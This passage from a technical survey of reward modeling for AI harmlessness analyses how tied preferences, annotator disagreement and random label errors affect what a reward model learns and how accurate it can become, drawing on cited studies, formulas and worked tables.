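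Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, fit that last prediction, though they concern general quality rather than harm. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots, rising to 21.1% for closely matched ones. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses both models to rank chatbots, whereas earlier rankings counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

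Ignoring ties has different effects under the two models. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that Davidson's formula separates whether there is a winner from which response wins. When there is a winner, each response's chance of being it follows the Bradley-Terry curve exactly. If Davidson's model is right, a developer can drop every tie and still learn the correct score gaps from the remaining pairs. Rao and Kupper's formula doesn't separate this way, so if their model is right, dropping ties exaggerates the gaps.

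The table gives the score gaps that a plain Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data, using k = 3 and v = 1.

| True gap | How annotators produce ties | A wins | Tie | Learned gap, ties dropped | Learned gap, coin flips for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 0.87 | 0.11 | 3.98 | 2.54 |
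| 3 | Davidson | 0.67 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Settling ties by coin flip shrinks the gaps between responses under either model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves this for the Rao-Kupper model and shows that no gap shrinks by more than log((1 + k²)/(2k)), which is 0.51 for k = 3. Small gaps therefore lose a larger share of their size than big ones. Under Davidson's model with v = 1, coin flips halve every gap.

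The shrinkage doesn't reverse the order of two responses in either case. But it matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward is weighed against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If every gap between rewards is half its proper size, the same improvement in safety justifies a smaller change from the assistant's old behaviour. A developer could correct a uniform halving by lowering the penalty, but that wouldn't correct the uneven shrinkage in the Rao-Kupper rows.

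It's unclear whether either model describes how annotators judge harm. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted much worse than simpler rules, such as ignoring ties, but it compared learning algorithms, not texts. Both models also assume that ties depend on the difference between the responses. Annotators may instead click "tie" because they can't tell which response is worse. Workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study, for example, may not have known whether a drug recipe would work. If one recipe were far more dangerous than the other, treating the tie as equality would teach the reward model something false. Meta's weakest option combined "negligibly better" with "unsure", so its data doesn't show which one an annotator meant.

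### Training on half-labels

A reward model can learn from ties without a new formula. The developer labels the pair 0.5, which produces the same loss as a pair on which annotators are evenly split. The loss is lowest when d, the difference between the two scores, is zero, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together. Labeling ties by coin flip produces the same loss on average but adds noise, because each label trains the model to score one response above the other.

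Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn this into a general argument for finer labels. They assume that the mean label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. If that share is 80%, annotators without a tie option must label the pair 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With a tie option that counts as 0.5, they could answer "A" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, which also averages 0.8 but lowers the variance of a label from 0.16 to 0.06. They prove that less noisy labels of this kind make it harder for a model to fit random variation in the data.

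This assumption is hard to meet. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model, they call a tie whenever the difference is too small to notice, even if most of them would pick the same response when forced to choose. With a true gap of 1, a forced choice with no threshold would favour A 73% of the time, but A's wins plus half the ties average only 68%. Counting each tie as half a win for each response is then less noisy than choosing a winner by coin flip, but equally biased.

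Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators what the labels mean in numbers, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This would make the labels easier to use, but annotators would have to predict other people's judgements of harm instead of giving their own.

### Does keeping ties give better reward models?

Several experiments support dropping close pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, used it to measure the gap between the two responses' scores in each pair, and then trained new models without the pairs that had the smallest gaps. They report that the new models did better on their accuracy measure and produced assistants that GPT-4 judged to be better.

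They also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times for fewer than 40% of pairs, and it agreed with the original labels less than half the time. Among the 20% with the largest gaps, it gave the same answer all twelve times for more than half the pairs, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. Small gaps therefore tend to mark pairs with unreliable labels.

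But one of the measures Lin and colleagues use, "calibrated accuracy", is calculated from the reward model's own score gaps. It measures the model's confidence, and training on pairs with large gaps will tend to raise that confidence whether or not the model is right more often. The filter also removes pairs that the first reward model scored almost equally, which are not always ties. A subtle harm that the model hasn't learned to detect would produce a small gap, and removing those pairs would leave the next model no better at detecting it.

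Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO) on translation and summarisation. DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it during training. To make ties for translation, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and paired the two whose automatic quality scores were closest. For the pair with a clear winner, they used the best and worst translations.

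Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the translations worse, which supports the common practice of dropping ties. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao-Kupper or Davidson, the models trained with the ties performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the starting model.

The models trained only on clear pairs gave most unseen ties a preference probability near 0 or 1, rather than treating the two responses as equal. At one setting, the score gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper formula reduced this to 1.3. The model trained this way also recognised 72% of new ties, compared with 33% for the model trained only on clear pairs, but its success rate on clear pairs was lower, at 75% compared with 87%.

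If harmlessness data behaves like translation data, a reward model trained without ties could score one of two equally good refusals much higher than the other. Reinforcement learning would then push the assistant towards whatever feature raised the score. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same fault in reward models for generated video and also uses a tie-aware loss to correct it.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used Anthropic's data, which is more relevant to harm, but they had no ties labeled by people. Instead, they used two language models to identify pairs whose responses were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2%). Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had no preference in 20% of their answers on pairs from the same source, so AI labels may miss most of the ties that people would report.

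A tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties in the training set grew, most clearly when every pair was a tie. To judge the responses, Liu, Ge and Zhu asked the same two language models which was more helpful, so the result doesn't show that either method produced a less harmful assistant.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of possible score gaps into seven intervals, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with ties ("approximately equal") in the centre. The reward model learns the boundaries from the data. With three intervals and symmetric boundaries, this would be the Rao-Kupper model.

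They trained three language models on two datasets with graded human preferences, and compared their method with three simpler ways to use preference strength, including the fixed margins from Llama 2. On the safety questions in the RM-Bench benchmark, the symmetric version of their method beat all three alternatives in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On the safety questions in another benchmark, RewardBench, it did so in only two. The gains on safety are less consistent than the average scores across all subjects suggest. The experiment also can't show how much the middle interval contributed, since every method used the other levels of preference too.

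Ties may be most useful for teaching a reward model what to ignore. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safe response was always preferred. The researchers inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. A model that had learned to reward emojis would fail the test. They then added ties that paired a safe response with a copy of it without emojis, each equally likely to be labeled the winner.

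A small Llama model picked the safe response in 59.3% of test pairs when trained with 500 randomly chosen ties, and in 68.4% when trained with the 500 ties on which the model's score gap had been largest. The method favours large gaps because the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores as equal. A pair of equally harmless refusals that differ only in length or tone could serve the same purpose as the emoji pairs, which is a reason to keep it.

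However, annotators' ties are less certain than these, which were equal by design. If one refusal contained a dangerous hint that the annotator missed, training on the tie would teach the model to ignore the hint. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data.

The choice between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5 may matter little when ties are exact and labels plentiful. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simple puzzle games, compared the two options and found small differences, some favouring each. Its ties came from a program that found identical errors in two predictions, so they had none of the uncertainty of a human "tie".

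Together, the experiments are stronger evidence against forcing ties into wins than for any particular way of keeping them. Recording ties takes little effort and lets a developer try each treatment later, whereas a forced choice destroys the information. Ties on harm also need a safety label, because without one a tie between two refusals looks the same in the training data as a tie between two working bomb recipes.

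## How accurate can any model be when annotators disagree?

If two annotators agree on 63% of preference pairs, the best possible model would match one annotator's label on between 63% and 75.5% of them. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the accuracy ceiling can have, though many researchers treat it as the highest score a model can reach. Where the ceiling falls depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

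### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

For a pair of responses, A and B, let p be the share of annotators who would call A less harmful. Two annotators picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability p² + (1 - p)². A model does best by always giving the more popular answer, which matches a random annotator's choice with probability p or 1 - p, whichever is larger.

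Both results are simpler in terms of d = |2p - 1|, which is 0 when annotators split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. On a single pair, agreement is (1 + d²)/2 and the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2. If 80% of annotators would choose A, d is 0.6. Two annotators then agree 68% of the time, while a model that answers "A" is right 80% of the time. The model's accuracy is higher than the agreement rate because it always gives the majority answer, while a fifth of annotators give the other one.

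Writing E for the average over all pairs gives

agreement = (1 + E[d²])/2,

accuracy ceiling = (1 + E[d])/2.

Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so E[d²] is at most E[d] and the ceiling is at least as high as agreement. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which limits the ceiling from above. With A for agreement,

A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A - 1))/2.

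For A = 0.63, the square root is √0.26, or about 0.51, so the upper limit on accuracy is 75.5%. The table shows four patterns of opinion that all produce 63% agreement.

| Pattern of opinion | Agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 26% of pairs, evenly split on 74% | 63% | 63% |
| Split 90 to 10 on 41% of pairs, evenly split on 59% | 63% | 66% |
| Splits that vary smoothly between pairs (a symmetric beta distribution) | 63% | 72% |
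| Split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair | 63% | 75.5% |

The top row shows what happens when annotators must choose between equally harmful responses. If they choose at random on 74% of pairs, no model can score above 63%, even if it is right about every pair in which one response is more harmful. In the bottom row, every pair has a majority answer, but a model that always gave that answer would still disagree with about a quarter of the labels.

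The same formula gives ranges for other published agreement rates, if they are treated as agreement between two random annotators.

| Labels | Agreement | Range of the accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmlessness preferences | 60.9% | 60.9 to 73.4% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety preferences | 66.5% | 66.5 to 78.7% |
| InstructGPT, training contractors | 72.6% | 72.6 to 83.6% |
| BeaverTails, safe/unsafe labels | 81.7% | 81.7 to 89.8% |

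The range of possible ceilings is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when agreement is 62.5%. Agreement on harm preferences is usually close to that value, so it narrows down the ceiling less than a higher or lower rate would.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's 63% agreement figure runs from about 58 to 68%. Agreement of 58% would put the ceiling between 58 and 70%, while agreement of 68% would put it between 68 and 80%.

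### When the annotators are not interchangeable

The upper limit holds only if annotators are interchangeable. Both labels must come from the same population of annotators, and the annotators must not influence each other. Anthropic's figure does not meet this condition because it compares researchers with crowdworkers.

Let x be 2p - 1 for the workers and y the same quantity for the researchers. Both run from -1, when everyone in the group chooses B, to 1, when everyone chooses A. Agreement between the groups is (1 + E[xy])/2, and the ceiling for a model scored against the workers' labels is (1 + E[|x|])/2. Since xy is never larger than |x|, the ceiling is still at least as high as the agreement, 63%. But the upper limit of 75.5% no longer holds. If the workers all applied one standard perfectly and the researchers all applied a different one, x would be 1 or -1 on every pair, and a model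 could match all of the workers' labels.

The range of 63 to 75.5% therefore applies to Anthropic's data only if the researchers and workers judged by the same standard. Otherwise, the highest accuracy a model could reach against the workers' labels could be anywhere from 63 to 100%. To narrow that range, Anthropic would have needed two workers to label the same pairs. In either case, 63% was not a limit on the model, so it was not an anomaly that the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

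The ceiling also assumes that the model's only input is the text. If annotators differ consistently, a model that also received the identity of each pair's annotator could predict that person's answers and score higher.

### The same limit for correlations

Psychologists have known a version of this result for more than a century. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct for it.

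Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, derive the correction from a simple model in which each observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. It also equals the correlation between two equally good measurements of the same thing. The correlation between two imperfect measures is then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

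Spearman found that ratings of brothers' mental traits correlated at 0.52. After he corrected for the ratings' low reliability, the estimate rose to 0.81.

A predictor's correlation with a measurement can't exceed the square root of that measurement's reliability, because neither the true correlation nor the predictor's own reliability can exceed 1. If two measurements correlate at 0.26, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.51 with either of them. Agreement between measurements is therefore not a ceiling on correlation, just as it isn't one on accuracy, because a perfect predictor adds no error of its own.

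Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, extended this reasoning to categories such as medical diagnoses. For harm labels, let p be the share of annotators who would label a response unsafe, and let P be the average of p, meaning the overall rate of "unsafe" labels. Agreement between two random annotators exceeds chance agreement by 2Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p between responses. Perfect agreement would exceed it by 2P(1 - P). Kappa is the ratio of the two:

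kappa = Var(p)/(P(1 - P)).

The denominator is the variance of a single label, so kappa is the share of that variance that comes from differences between responses. The rest depends on which annotator labeled the response, so a model that sees only the text can't predict it. The best predictor of a label is p, whose correlation with the label is √kappa.

If annotators choose the first and second responses equally often overall, kappa is 2A - 1, where A is the agreement rate, and the upper limit on accuracy is (1 + √kappa)/2. Agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26 and a highest possible correlation of 0.51.

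The correlation limit is more informative than the accuracy ceiling when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe and annotators label 95% of responses correctly. A flawless model would match 95% of an annotator's labels, but a program that always answers "safe" would match 94%, so accuracy barely distinguishes the two. Kappa is 0.14, so even the flawless model's correlation with the labels is about 0.38.

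In Kraemer's model, kappa is also the rate at which a second annotator says "unsafe" after the first has said "unsafe", minus the rate at which the second says "unsafe" after the first has said "safe". For the annotators with 85 joint "safe" labels, 5 joint "unsafe" ones and a kappa of 0.44, the two rates are 50% and about 6%.

Unreliable labels also make real patterns harder to detect. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether harm labels are related to some feature of responses that can be measured without error. Kraemer's formula implies that the test needs nearly four times as many responses (1/0.26) with labels that have a kappa of 0.26 as with perfectly reliable labels.

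A low kappa doesn't always mean that better annotators could raise the limit much. At a prevalence of 5%, even 95% accuracy gives a kappa of only about 0.45. Kraemer points out that few medical tests are more than 95% accurate, so a kappa of 0.45 may be near the best possible for that population.

The label format can lower the limit too. Suppose annotators rate severity on a continuous scale with a reliability of 0.70, and a developer converts the ratings to safe/unsafe labels at a fixed cutoff. Kraemer calculates that kappa is then at most 0.494, assuming normally distributed scores. A model's highest possible correlation with one annotator's answer falls from 0.84 to 0.70, even though no annotator's opinion has changed.

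### Models that score above agreement

Published results fit the formulas. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems that scored above annotator agreement, with median agreement of 0.75 and median performance of 0.836. The systems came from six papers on tasks such as finding heart attacks in medical records and detecting pronunciation errors. In one contest to extract timelines from clinical notes, many systems scored above the agreement between annotators, and a few also scored above the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator who settled their disputes.

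These cases disprove the claim that agreement is always a ceiling, but they don't show how often models exceed it, because Boguslav and Cohen asked a literature search service to look for such systems. Among the systems in their data that scored below agreement, median performance was 0.5865 and median agreement was 0.7647, which means many models were far from any ceiling. Some comparisons also put a system's F1 score next to the annotators' kappa, but the two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. That is common when annotators mark phrases in a text, but not when they choose between two responses.

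Simulations avoid these problems. In the basic simulation by Richie and colleagues, each item has a random value x, and each annotator labels it positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(-x)). Positive and negative labels are equally common, so the formulas predict a kappa of E[d²], about 0.17, between two annotators and E[d], about 0.35, between the best possible model and one annotator. The simulated kappas given earlier were about 0.16 and 0.35, so Richie and colleagues' model had reached the ceiling.

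They then varied four conditions: how much the two annotators differed in strictness, how consistent they were, whether the model lacked a piece of information that the annotators used, and whether the model's answers were random or fixed. The model scored above the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations. These included a case that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the annotators, a small difference in strictness and some missing information.

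Differences in strictness between annotators widened the model's lead. A model trained on both annotators' labels learns a standard between theirs, so it is closer to each annotator than the two annotators are to each other.

All eight exceptions involved a model that lacked information. When the model always gave its likeliest answer, the only exception occurred where annotators were most consistent and equally strict, and the missing information mattered most. Agreement is therefore a lower limit on the ceiling but not on any particular model's score. A reward model that can't tell whether a drug recipe would work may score below the agreement of annotators who can.

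Mistaking annotator agreement for a ceiling can lead developers to stop improving a model too early. Richie and colleagues point to SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity. Its creators collected new ratings partly because models had matched annotator agreement on older sets, which they took to mean that models could not improve further on those sets. A developer who stopped improving a reward model at 63% accuracy for the same reason could miss up to 12 percentage points.

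Similar estimates still appear as "upper bounds" in studies of AI judges. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human annotators on 20 datasets. Where several people had judged the same items, the study calculated an upper bound from how well one person's judgements matched the combined judgements of all. This bound measures how well a typical person predicts the group, and a model can do better. On ratings of computer-generated recipes, GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.78 with the combined judgements, above the upper bound of 0.65.

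On DICES, a collection of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, the human kappas were 0.27 and 0.32 for two parts of the data. The six models that most often gave valid answers all had negative kappas on both parts, which a ceiling does not explain. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to the models' guardrails, which can stop a model from giving a judgement.

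### Easy and hard pairs

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) divides items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator independently tosses a coin. This matches the pattern at the low end of the range, where the accuracy ceiling equals agreement. If the two labels are equally common among easy and hard items, kappa equals the share of easy items. At 63% agreement, 26% of pairs would be easy.

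Under this model, a developer can't clean the data by keeping only the pairs on which two annotators agree. Of every 100 pairs, the annotators would agree on 26 easy ones and, by luck, on half of the 74 hard ones, so 37 of the 63 remaining labels would come from coin tosses.

Even data with high agreement contains some labels that annotators agreed on by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider 1,000 items on which two annotators agree 900 times, with a kappa of 0.80. About 100 of the 900 agreements would be due to chance, and the number could plausibly be as high as 125. For a researcher to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the agreed labels were sound, the annotators could disagree on at most 33 of the 1,000 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

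Agreement by luck is much rarer with more annotators. If five people label 1,000 items and are unanimous on 660, kappa is probably about 0.64, lower than in the example with two annotators. But five people guessing at random seldom all choose the same label, so at most about 5% of the unanimous labels would be due to luck. A dataset with a low kappa can therefore still contain a large, reliable subset.

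Hard items also make models difficult to compare. Two reward models that are equally good on easy pairs may get different scores because one guessed more coin tosses correctly. If 740 of 1,000 test pairs are coin tosses and the two models' answers on those pairs are unrelated, luck could produce a difference of up to about 38 pairs. That is nearly 4 percentage points, which is larger than many gains a developer might want to measure.

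Beigman Klebanov and Beigman have some evidence for the coin tosses. In an earlier study of metaphor, annotators who revisited their work after four to eight weeks withdrew some of their labels. But they acknowledge that a strict division into easy and hard items is a simplification. Items can have several degrees of difficulty, and annotators can make mistakes on easy ones. Such in-between cases would raise the ceiling above agreement.

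### A limit on the annotators' own accuracy

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* shows that agreement also limits how accurate annotators can be against the unobserved true labels. Two annotators always agree when both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the rate at which both are right. If one annotator is at least as likely to be right on items the other gets right as on items overall, that rate is at least the product of their accuracies. The product therefore can't exceed their agreement rate.

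If interchangeable annotators agree 63% of the time, their average accuracy can be at most √0.63, or 79%. The limit is lower when they choose between two options. Whatever the true answer to a pair is, the share of annotators who give it can't exceed the share who give the most popular answer. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed the accuracy ceiling, which is at most 75.5%. This holds for any standard of harm that gives one fixed answer for each pair.

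The limit on the product holds even when the annotators aren't interchangeable, so it can apply to Anthropic's comparison between groups. If the crowdworkers made the intended choice on 90% of pairs, the researchers could have done so on at most 70%. The agreement rate doesn't show which group was more accurate.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* pairs this upper limit on people's accuracy with a lower limit for models. Under certain conditions, a model's accuracy against the true labels is at least as high as its agreement with the combined human labels. SemBERT, a language model published in 2020, agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of items in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The estimated upper limit for the average annotator was 87.9%. If the conditions hold, SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator whose labels were used to score it.

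One condition is that, when the combined human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the mistake. The researchers confirmed this in tests where people and models identified the most common colour or shape in an image, which they could check because they knew the right answers. This is less safe to assume for judgements of harm, because a reward model trained on annotators' labels tends to repeat their shared mistakes.

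### Estimating the ceiling item by item

If researchers knew p for every pair, they could calculate the accuracy ceiling exactly. In practice they have a few labels per item and must estimate p from those. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, August 2026) examines how this estimation goes wrong for labels of emotion, offensiveness and irony.

The obvious way to estimate the accuracy ceiling gives too high a figure when each item has few labels. It takes the share of labels that the most popular answer received on each item and averages it over all items. Suppose three annotators each toss a coin to label a pair of responses with no right answer. A quarter of the time all three coins match, and the most popular answer gets 100% of the labels. Otherwise it gets two thirds. The average is 75%, although no model could predict more than 50%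 of the tosses on average.

The next table applies this method to the two extreme patterns that produce 63% agreement.

| Labels per pair | Estimate if 26% of pairs are unanimous and 74% evenly split | Estimate if every pair is split 75.5 to 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| 15 | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| Unlimited (true ceiling) | 63% | 75.5% |

With three labels per pair, the two patterns give the same estimate, which is above the true ceiling in both cases. For a choice between two options, the estimate from two or three labels always equals (1 + A)/2, so it contains no information beyond the agreement rate A, even though it looks like an independent measurement of the ceiling.

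Inoshita measured the bias on simulated labels in seven categories, where the best possible model would have been wrong 26.1% of the time. The obvious method underestimated this error rate by 7.2 percentage points with three labels per item and by 4.4 points with five. The NSB estimator overestimated it by 6.4 and 4.0 points. A method that used information from similar items was almost unbiased on average, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three labels and 89% with five. The simulated data followed the kind of distribution this method assumes, so the method may do worse on real labels.

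The method used to estimate unavoidable error can reverse a conclusion about a real model. Inoshita grouped the emotions in GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each, into seven classes. Depending on the method, the estimated unavoidable error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, which puts the accuracy ceiling between about 61% and 74%. A widely used classifier was wrong on 38.8% of labels, so it was either roughly at the ceiling or 13 percentage points below it.

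Inoshita's only firm conclusion about GoEmotions is that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. To get this cautious figure, Inoshita tried to subtract careless answers from the disagreement, but with so few labels per text, the method couldn't cleanly separate carelessness from the bias described above. Careless answers lower the accuracy ceiling but don't necessarily lower the learning limit.

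Inoshita's most harm-related dataset contains 10,753 texts, each labelled by five people as offensive or not. The estimated unavoidable error was 17.3 to 21.2%, which puts the accuracy ceiling at about 79 to 83%. The range is narrower partly because each text has more labels. These figures don't carry over to harm preferences, because annotators judged the offensiveness of single texts rather than comparing texts for harm.

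Adding more pairs with two labels each makes the agreement rate more precise but gives no more information about how opinion is spread. Kraemer noted in 1979 that researchers could in theory recover that spread by collecting many independent judgements of each case, though this is often impractical.

For harm preferences, a small study might be enough to tell whether pairs are a mix of clear cases and coin tosses or are all equally uncertain, if each pair gets enough labels. With four labels per pair, annotators would be unanimous on 35% of pairs in the first case and 33% in the second, and a developer would need well over 1,000 pairs to detect the difference. With ten labels per pair, the figures would be 26% and 6%, and 100 pairs would usually be enough. Patterns between these two extremes would take more pairs to identify.

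## Can a model become more accurate than its training labels?

Yes, if the annotators' errors are random. Suppose two annotators agree on only 63% of preference pairs because each mistakenly picks the more harmful response in about a quarter of them, at random. A model trained on enough of these labels can still learn which response is less harmful in nearly every pair. Such errors increase the number of labels a developer needs, but they don't limit how accurate the model can become.

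### Why random errors cancel

Let p be the share of people who would call response A less harmful after careful thought, and let e be the probability that an annotator reverses the answer by accident. The share of labels in A's favour is then

p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e = e + (1 - 2e)p.

If p is 0.80 and e is 0.245, A gets 65% of the labels. Its lead is smaller than it should be, but A still gets most of the labels, as it does for any e below 0.5. At 0.5, each response gets half the labels whatever people think, and above 0.5 the worse response gets most of them.

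If everyone would choose A on reflection, a single label with this error rate is right 75.5% of the time. A majority of five labels is right 90% of the time, and a majority of fifteen is right 98.5% of the time. Developers rarely collect fifteen labels for one pair, but a reward model gets a similar benefit by pooling labels across comparable pairs.

Random errors also leave the ranking of models intact. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains this result, which goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988). If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model that is wrong on a share R of the pairs disagrees with a share e + (1 - 2e)R of the labels. With e at 0.245, a flawless model disagrees with 24.5% of the labels, and a model that is wrong on 10% of pairs disagrees with 29.6%. The flawless model can't score above the accuracy ceiling of 75.5%, but given enough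 labels it will outscore every worse model.

*Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports an extreme case in which noise changed 45% of the training labels. The model's accuracy against the true labels still approached 100% as the training set grew. The researchers had matched the model to the type of noise in the data, which a developer working with human labels can't be sure of doing.

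### What random errors cost

Accidental reversals multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 - 2e, which is about a half when e is 0.245. If the split is close to even, they hardly change the random variation in a sample of labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring a lead half as large with the same relative precision takes four times as many labels. In general, it takes 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors.

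A developer can use the agreement rate to estimate how many more labels are needed to make up for annotator errors. If both annotators have the same error rate e, (1 - 2e)² equals 2A - 1 on pairs with a clear answer, where A is the agreement rate. At 63% agreement, 2A - 1 is 0.26, so the developer needs 1/0.26, or about 3.8 times as many labels as with error-free annotators.

| Chance that an annotator reverses the answer | Agreement between two annotators | Labels needed, as a multiple of error-free labels |
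|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 24.5% | 63% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 100 |

If random reversals explained all the disagreement in Anthropic's data, its 44,000 harmlessness comparisons would provide about as much information as 11,000 error-free ones, a ratio of about four to one. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate, 58 to 68%, puts this ratio between 2.8 and 6.3. The ratio is higher for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred. Estimating a 90 to 10 split to the same precision takes about nine times as many noisy labels as error-free ones, though it takes few labels to find which response is preferred.

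The factor 1/(1 - 2e)² also appears in the Angluin-Laird learning guarantee, where it multiplies the number of labels that is enough to find an accurate model. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar guarantee for DPO and related methods. If the two kinds of example are well separated, a model's error stays near zero up to a maximum flip rate, which approaches 50% as the dataset grows. Examples that are harder to tell apart need far more data. Their proof covers only the early part of training and a simplified picture of how a language model represents text.

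Labelling many items once each costs about the same in total as labelling fewer items several times each and taking a majority vote. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) finds single labels slightly cheaper, not counting the cost of producing new items.

### Close preferences and rare harms

Some questions take many judgements to settle even when nobody makes mistakes. If 63% of people would call A less harmful, a developer needs about 57 judgements to tell this from an even split, because that many give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true figure is 52%, the margin must shrink to 2 points, which takes about 2,400 judgements. Even then, sampling luck would leave the result unclear about half the time. If a quarter of the labels were randomly reversed, the 2,400 would rise to more than 9,000.

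A reward model that gets a 52 to 48 pair wrong does little damage, since nearly half of all people would make the same choice. But labels alone can't show whether a pair is really close. A 63 to 37 split could reflect what people think, or it could be a 75 to 25 split narrowed by accidental reversals.

Rare harms are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, with 1% unsafe responses and 95% accurate annotators, only 16% of the "unsafe" labels are right. A model can still learn to rank responses by risk from these labels. If a response has probability u of being unsafe, an annotator will label it unsafe with probability 0.05 + 0.9u. This rises with u, so riskier responses get higher predictions.

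The predicted probabilities are wrong, however. The model gives a certainly safe response a 5% chance of being unsafe, and its average prediction is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. If a developer wants to block every response with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, applying that cutoff to the model's predictions would also block responses whose true chance is as low as 5.6%.

A cutoff of 50% would still be correct here, but only because annotators are equally accurate on both kinds of response. If they instead recognise 95% of safe responses and 70% of unsafe ones, a response must have a 69% chance of being unsafe before the model's prediction reaches 50%. With a 50% cutoff, the model would let through many responses that are more likely unsafe than safe. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the cutoff, but agreement between annotators doesn't reveal both rates.

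Training also requires more labels when harmful responses are rare. If only 1% of responses are harmful, a program that always answers "safe" has an error rate of 1%, so a useful model must have a lower one. Under the Angluin-Laird guarantee, lowering the target error from 10% to 1% requires 100 times as many labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* uses a sharper bound, under which the same reduction requires about ten times as many.

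### How reversed labels shrink score gaps

Random label reversals also shrink the score gaps that reward models learn from preference pairs. They pull the preferred response's share of the labels towards 50%, as coin flips for ties do. The table assumes that annotators reverse 24.5% of labels.

| True gap | A's share of error-free labels | A's share of actual labels | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
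| 0.2 | 55% | 53% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 1.12 |

Small gaps shrink by about half and large ones by much more. However harmful B is, A can't get more than 75.5% of the labels, so the learned gap can't exceed log(0.755/0.245), or 1.13. If a polite refusal should score 1 point above a rude one and 6 points above a working recipe for poison, the learned gaps would be 0.48 and 1.12, so the recipe would lose only about twice as much reward as the rude refusal. In practice, the reward model gives each response a single score, and these shrunken gaps don't add up consistently, so training would produce a compromise between them.

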